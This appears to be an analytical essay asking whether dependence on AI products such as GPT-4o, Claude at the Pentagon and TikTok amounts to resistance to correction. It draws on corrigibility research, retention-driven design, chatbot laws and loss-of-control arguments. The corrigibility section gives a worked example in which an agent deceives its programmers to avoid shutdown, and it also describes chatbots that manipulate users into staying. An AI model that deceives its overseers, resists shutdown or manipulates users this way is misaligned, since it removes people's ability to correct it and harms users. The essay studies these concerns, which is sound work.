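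$12,000 ÷ ($100,000 − $20,000) = 15%.

Many hospitals would put the chance lower and skip the rehearsals. But if the fallback would also prevent $80,000 of harm to patients that the hospital doesn't pay for, the break-even chance for the hospital and patients combined is only 7.5%. This is a reason for a regulator to require rehearsals in hospitals, but not in a firm that uses AI to write advertisements.

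### Developers' rules and tests for retention-seeking

Some developers have published rules against making people dependent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who wants to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

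These rules apply to what a model does in a conversation. A company can train a model to follow them and still choose between two versions based on how many users come back. Outsiders can test the model's replies, but they can't see which version the company rejected or why.

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, is one such test. It uses 660 prompts to look for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including attempts to keep users by posing as their friend. Other language models judge the replies. Across 14 models, all of them now old, manipulative behaviour of some kind appeared in 48% of cases on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B posed as the user's friend in 97% of the tests for that behaviour.

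A team could use DarkBench as a rough measure of dependence when it decides which changes to keep. Penalizing dependence had little downside in the earlier example of a selection loop, but only because the team could measure dependence perfectly. DarkBench scores single replies, so it can't detect stored memories or a daily habit. Nobody has shown that models with lower scores make users less dependent, though the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to expect a link. A developer that trained its chatbot to score lower on DarkBench might also make it needlessly cold to lonely people.

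OpenAI reported that, in its own test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. The company did not report whether users then relied on ChatGPT less.

### Laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, the app must also remind users that they are not talking to a human at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California requires such reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

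Telling users that a chatbot is an AI may do little to reduce dependence, since it did not protect people from flattery in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Break reminders may help a little more, because many people in Allcott and colleagues' phone study wanted to use their phones less. An early draft of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore regulates what companies must tell users much more than which features they may select.

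The European Commission has targeted design more directly. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act because the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of addiction. It suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time and introduce effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the finding, which is preliminary and does not oblige the company to change anything.

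Regulators could require companies to offer settings and then measure whether people keep them. This would partly address the usual objection that regulators can't tell an addictive feature from a good one, since both bring people back. Most people who received the time-limit tool in the phone study kept using it. No comparable study has yet tested either state's chatbot law.

### Notice, continued access and preserved models

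Anthropic promises software developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The GSA's clause requires a contractor to tell the agency within five business days of learning that a model will become unavailable, and to try to provide its successor. If the contractor itself wants to add or replace a model, it normally has to give 30 days' notice.

Advance notice gives people time to test a replacement, move their files or say goodbye, but it also leaves a known fault in service for longer. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April 2025 update within days, and a strict 30-day notice rule could have kept that version in use for a month. The GSA clause has separate rules for emergency changes, so its effect on safety fixes will depend on what contractors and officials treat as an emergency.

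In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights makes retirement reversible, which might make a developer more willing to retire a model. It does little for users who lose access to the model, and keeping the weights secure costs money. GPT-4o's supporters asked OpenAI for a similar promise as a last resort.

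Keeping a retired model available helps attached users much more. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, so they didn't suddenly lose it. For a harmless model, the main drawback may be the computing capacity this requires. For a model with a fault, like GPT-4o, the people most affected by the fault would keep using the model.

A developer can limit that harm by closing the old model to new users and letting the number of existing users shrink. If 5% of the remaining users leave each month, 54% are left after a year and 29% after two. The least attached users will probably leave first, so a final shutdown may be harder on the last few hundred than it would have been on the average user at the start. This approach suits a model whose only fault is an outdated style. If the model gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, the developer should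 withdraw it at once and spend the money saved on helping users through the change.

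## Whether dependence counts as resistance to correction

TikTok's US business remained under Chinese ownership for a year past the legal deadline for its sale, although the app's ranking formula did not obstruct the sale. Whether such a product "resists" correction depends on whether the word describes how a system behaves or how hard people find it to change their minds about a technology. Writers have used the related word "corrigible", meaning open to correction, in both ways.

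### Corrigibility as conduct

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the word to an AI system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They set four minimum conditions:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage.
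- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They worry that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on. Suppose that an agent scores 10 for doing its task and 4 for shutting down when its programmers press a button, and that it expects them to press the button half the time. By deceiving them it can cut that chance to 10%, which costs it one point of its task score. Its expected scores are

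honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5,

so it deceives them. Raising the shutdown score to 10 removes the incentive. But if the programmers raise it to 16, the agent may gain by provoking them into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues found no scoring rule that met all their requirements, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

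A formula that ranks videos makes no such calculation, so by this definition a product can be very hard to remove without being incorrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives sycophancy as an example of a fault that developers discover only after release. GPT-4o's April 2025 update had this fault, and OpenAI corrected it within days. Users' attachment to GPT-4o later delayed its retirement, but that attachment was a property of the users, not of the model.

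The condition that a system must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it could be read more broadly. If a shutdown would ruin the programmers, the system has arguably not preserved their ability to shut it down. But Soares and colleagues explain the condition in terms of new agents that an AI system might create, and don't discuss how a shutdown could harm the people who order it.

### Systems that become indispensable

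Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do consider that cost. Their running example is a highly competent future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. It might steer the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after the person has asked. They require three things of a system that leaves its user in control:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the user asks.
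- **Vigilance:** the user asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them than stopping. The system has to ensure this, so it can't mislead them.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does not leave the user, on average, below a neutral level of well-being.

Carey and Everitt also require caution, meaning that stopping the system must not leave the user below a neutral level, because an obedient system with a vigilant user can still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable". Suppose the neutral level, 0, is how well off someone would be if they had never used a chatbot. After two years its advice is harming them, and continuing would leave them at −3. But they have lost touch with the friends they used to ask for advice, so stopping would leave them at −5. A well-informed user would keep the chatbot, though they would have been better off never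 starting. The chatbot has obeyed every instruction and hidden nothing, but it fails the caution requirement because −5 is below 0.

With this neutral level, caution roughly limits transition cost. Losing a product that was merely useful returns people to 0, which caution allows, but people who lost friends or skills through using a product can end up below 0. The match is imperfect because the total also includes benefits people enjoyed before the shutdown.

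Soares and colleagues' definition partly concerns what a system attempts. Carey and Everitt consider only its behavior and the consequences, so a product can fail their conditions without planning anything. The result also depends on the user, so the same chatbot might pass with a new user and fail with someone who has relied on it for years. However, nobody can check for caution without knowing what users value, and a developer who knew that perfectly would have much less need for correction.

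Some companion apps may also fall short on vigilance. De Freitas and colleagues found that some apps answered a user's goodbye with emotional appeals, which work against the user's decision to leave whether or not the company planned them. The appeals delayed people only briefly, so the resistance was slight, but it came from the system itself.

### Collingridge on corrigible decisions

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the idea of corrigibility to decisions rather than to artificial agents. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and they can soon repair it.

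Collingridge thought most technologies become harder to correct as they spread. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. He called this entrenchment. His "dilemma of control" is that people can change a technology easily only while they know too little about its harms.

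*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes Collingridge's idea of "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He associated high control costs with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, in cases such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Looking for these signs would miss much of what entrenches a chatbot. OpenAI can swap one model for another in a day, but users' habits and attachments, and other people's software that depends on the old model, make the change difficult.

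In Collingridge's account of electricity planning, planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look correct. Similarly, a company optimizing for retention might add features for heavy users, see people adapt to them, and take the higher use as proof that people needed those features all along.

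Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it while a technology's harms are still unknown. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust. He therefore rejects the advice to make every technology easy to correct, and proposes keeping some corrigible options among those under development. A hospital deciding whether to rehearse a fallback for its AI system likewise doesn't know how much to spend on protection.

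### The case for counting dependence

The simplest argument for counting dependence as resistance to correction is that both can keep a faulty system in use. If a hospital's AI system misses urgent cases, patients suffer whether the system has disabled its off switch or the hospital has nobody left who could do the work without it. An inspector who tested only the switch would find the first problem but miss the second.

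A system can also stay in place because its overseers no longer want to remove it. In the model by Soares and colleagues, deceiving the programmers and physically blocking the shutdown button both lower the chance that they press it, and dependence does too. But a deceived programmer is wrong about whether pressing the button would help, while a dependent one may be right that it would now do more harm than good. Carey and Everitt's framework treats the first case as a failure of vigilance and the second as a failure of caution, and requires a system to avoid both.

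The word "resistance" can apply where there is no intention, as when doctors speak of antibiotic resistance in bacteria. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and the survivors multiply. A company that repeatedly keeps the versions of an AI product that people return to is also selecting, and it may end up with versions that people find hard to give up.

### The case against

An agent that resists correction can change its methods. If programmers guard the shutdown button, it might copy itself to another computer, and if they search for copies, it might mislead the searchers. A shortage of trained staff doesn't adapt in this way, so a hospital can remove that obstacle by retraining its nurses.

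Time and money remove many of the obstacles that come from dependence, such as an incompatible index or an uncertified replacement, but giving more time to an agent that resists correction might only let it strengthen its position.

The people who object to a correction may also be right. Soares and colleagues' definition covers whatever the creators *regard* as corrective, so a corrigible system would accept even a mistaken change. It is reasonable to require this of a machine whose judgement nobody can yet verify, but it would be wrong to require it of citizens. Users who complain that a replacement works badly, and a court that finds a government order unlawful, help a society discover its mistakes. Treating them as obstacles to correction assumes that whoever ordered the change was right.

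A definition of resistance broad enough to include dependence would also cover the electricity grid. Cutting off a city's power would be disastrous, partly because people have built so much around it, but we don't say that the grid resists being switched off. Collingridge's term "entrenched" describes the grid without attributing any behaviour to it. The distinction is also useful in practice, because entrenchment is handled with spare capacity and retraining, and resistance with containment.

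The comparison with antibiotics is the best reply to these objections, but it supports a narrower claim. Bacterial populations change in response to each new drug. Dependence would count as resistance in the same sense only if it changed in a similar way when people tried to correct a product.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide what kind of obstacle a correction has met:

1. Do corrections that the people in charge want become less likely, or slower and weaker, as a system stays in use? If not, there may be nothing to explain except a good product.
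2. Does the obstacle respond to new attempts, so that a method that worked before stops working?
3. Who produces it: the system, its maker, its users or someone else?
4. Would a funded transition remove it? Imagine that somebody pays for the replacement, the retraining and a period of running both systems.

For the kind of agent Soares and colleagues fear, the answers would be yes, yes, the system, and no. For the dental practice that lost its receptionist, they would be yes, no, the practice itself, and yes. The three best-documented removals fall between these extremes.

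| Test | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude at the Pentagon | TikTok in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the correction slower or weaker? | Completed 190 days after the first attempt, partly because of dependence | Completed 39 days late, mostly because the deadline moved | 368 days late and only partial, with dependence one possible cause |
| Did the obstacle respond? | Users tried new tactics, with less success | Little sign of it, though some officials waited for a settlement | Yes: TikTok mobilised its users and went to court |
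| Who produced it? | Users, and OpenAI through its abrupt first removal | Military and Palantir developers, and officials who had approved no substitute | TikTok, its users, President Trump and the Chinese government |
| Would a funded transition remove it? | For working routines, yes; for a lost companion, probably not | Probably | No, because a full sale also needed China's approval |

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the clearest case of entrenchment without resistance. The Pentagon had to find, approve and install other models, but then it moved its work to them. TikTok's removal met the most active opposition, but users' dependence is also hardest to separate from other causes of the opposition there. With GPT-4o, whether dependence counts as resistance varies with what a person lost. More notice could have preserved a writer's routine, but no amount of money would have given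 the user who called his companion Rui the same companion back.

The system itself did not block its removal in any of the three cases. That answer would change if a chatbot urged its users to campaign against its retirement, because it would be trying to influence the people who decide whether to retire it.

The tests apply only when somebody has tried to make a correction, so they miss cases where nobody tries. They also don't specify whose wishes count. For example, Pentagon leaders wanted to remove Claude, but some of their staff wanted to keep it.

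The answers about responding to new attempts at correction might also differ over a period of several years. If a company removed a feature that made people dependent but kept choosing changes by retention, it would tend to rebuild in another form what it had removed, as in the earlier invented example of a selection loop. This resembles antibiotic resistance much more than a city's reliance on electricity does.

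In 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating and then friendlier again. This hints that optimizing for retention can bring back features that were removed, though pressure to grow may not have been the reason in this case. A better test would track features that companies or regulators had removed and check whether similar ones returned more often at firms that choose features by how well they retain users.

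### Whether the firm is the missing agent

Unlike a ranking formula, a firm has aims, anticipates what regulators will do, and can try something else when one defence fails. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer sometimes restricts the openness of its AI model in order to keep leaving expensive. Perhaps we should judge the product and the company that defends it as one unit.

Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's view that those with a stake in an entrenched technology can shield it from criticism, partly because they can pay for more expertise than their critics. He also warned that a few experts can dominate a field. For example, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. AI companies have a strong advantage of this kind because they hold most of the data on how their products affect people.

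If Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility applied to firms, some of the conduct described earlier would fail them. For example, the head of Instagram publicised the large share of users who kept break reminders on after enabling them, but not the small share of teenagers who used the reminders at all. A corrigible firm would have told its overseers both figures.

But firms don't always defend their products from correction. OpenAI withdrew its own update, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A firm mostly defends its revenue and market position. It may replace a model that its customers love with a newer one, yet fight a rule that would let those customers leave.

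The firm is therefore a plausible candidate for the missing agent when the correction comes from outside, but a poor one when the firm is correcting itself. Treating the firm as the agent also changes the argument about retention, because a company that uses its customers' dependence to defeat a regulator is obstructing correction deliberately. Governments already have fines, disclosure orders and competition law to deal with this familiar problem.

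### Arguments about losing control of AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines humanity gradually losing control of AI as companies and governments use it to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a fall in reported crime. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complex for that, and millions of systems optimizing simple targets obstruct large attempts at reform. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. User retention is a good example of an easily measured goal, since counting returning users is much easier than finding out whether they are better off.

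In an interview, Filan (2021) asked Christiano why people could not simply take back the work they had delegated. Christiano gave two reasons. People may have no alternative that works nearly as well, and AI systems that do most of the world's work may be able to stop them. The Pentagon went months without an approved substitute for Claude, which is a small example of the first reason. None of the three removals is evidence that AI systems could stop people from taking work back.

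*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces these contributions, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want, and people's votes and purchases will have much less influence. Something similar already happens in oil-rich states that hardly need to tax their citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others, because companies can turn economic power into political power.

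That argument is almost the opposite of the one about retention. Optimizing for retention makes people need AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people. Both could happen in the same tax office, if it could no longer work without AI and no longer needed its clerks. But evidence for one doesn't support the other. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available a little longer because it didn't want to lose the subscribers who used it, and politicians cared about TikTok's users because they could vote. Those corrections were slow partly because what people wanted still mattered.

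Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, as "insufficiently sociologically specified". He accepts that these scenarios include feedback loops, but objects that every loop makes matters worse and that the people in the scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions have already struck over AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects many different paths, some with serious conflict.

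This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the public as passive, but it is weaker as a reason to expect that people will keep control. Jedlička says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and acknowledges that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect states to use AI to suppress it.

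Part of the missing sociology is who would oppose a correction and why, and dependence helps explain both. Jedlička lists lock-in and attachment among the relevant mechanisms, and imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers whose livelihoods depend on AI. The campaign for GPT-4o was a very small bloc of this kind, and it lost. Jedlička also expects people to resist AI out of an urge to win back a freedom taken from them, but the same urge can also protect an AI product. In Lai's sample, posts that described the loss of GPT-4o as forced were more likely to mention users' rights.

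*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that each time officials in an institution let an AI system bypass human judgement, they lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge it later. People would end up with votes and formal authority but little power. The paper describes a world around 2049, so nobody can yet test its full prediction. Today's evidence on lost skills, such as the colonoscopy studies, is mixed.

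Dependence fits one kind of loss of control better than others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses three kinds that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A person who can no longer manage without a chatbot has suffered a mild form of incapacitation, but this falls far short of domination or disenfranchisement.

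Even widespread incapacitation need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of restoring their influence. OpenAI's subscribers and the Pentagon could both leave their supplier, but mostly for another AI model. A funded transition of this kind can free an organisation from one faulty supplier without making it less reliant on AI. If AI did nearly all skilled work, the money for a transition would mostly buy more AI, and changing supplier would not remove a fault that all the available models shared.

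Governments could look for this problem by asking essential services how long they would need to restore acceptable service without AI, then rehearsing the recovery in a few places. If the time needed kept rising even when money was no constraint, Christiano's worry about missing alternatives would be coming true, however easily those services could switch between models.
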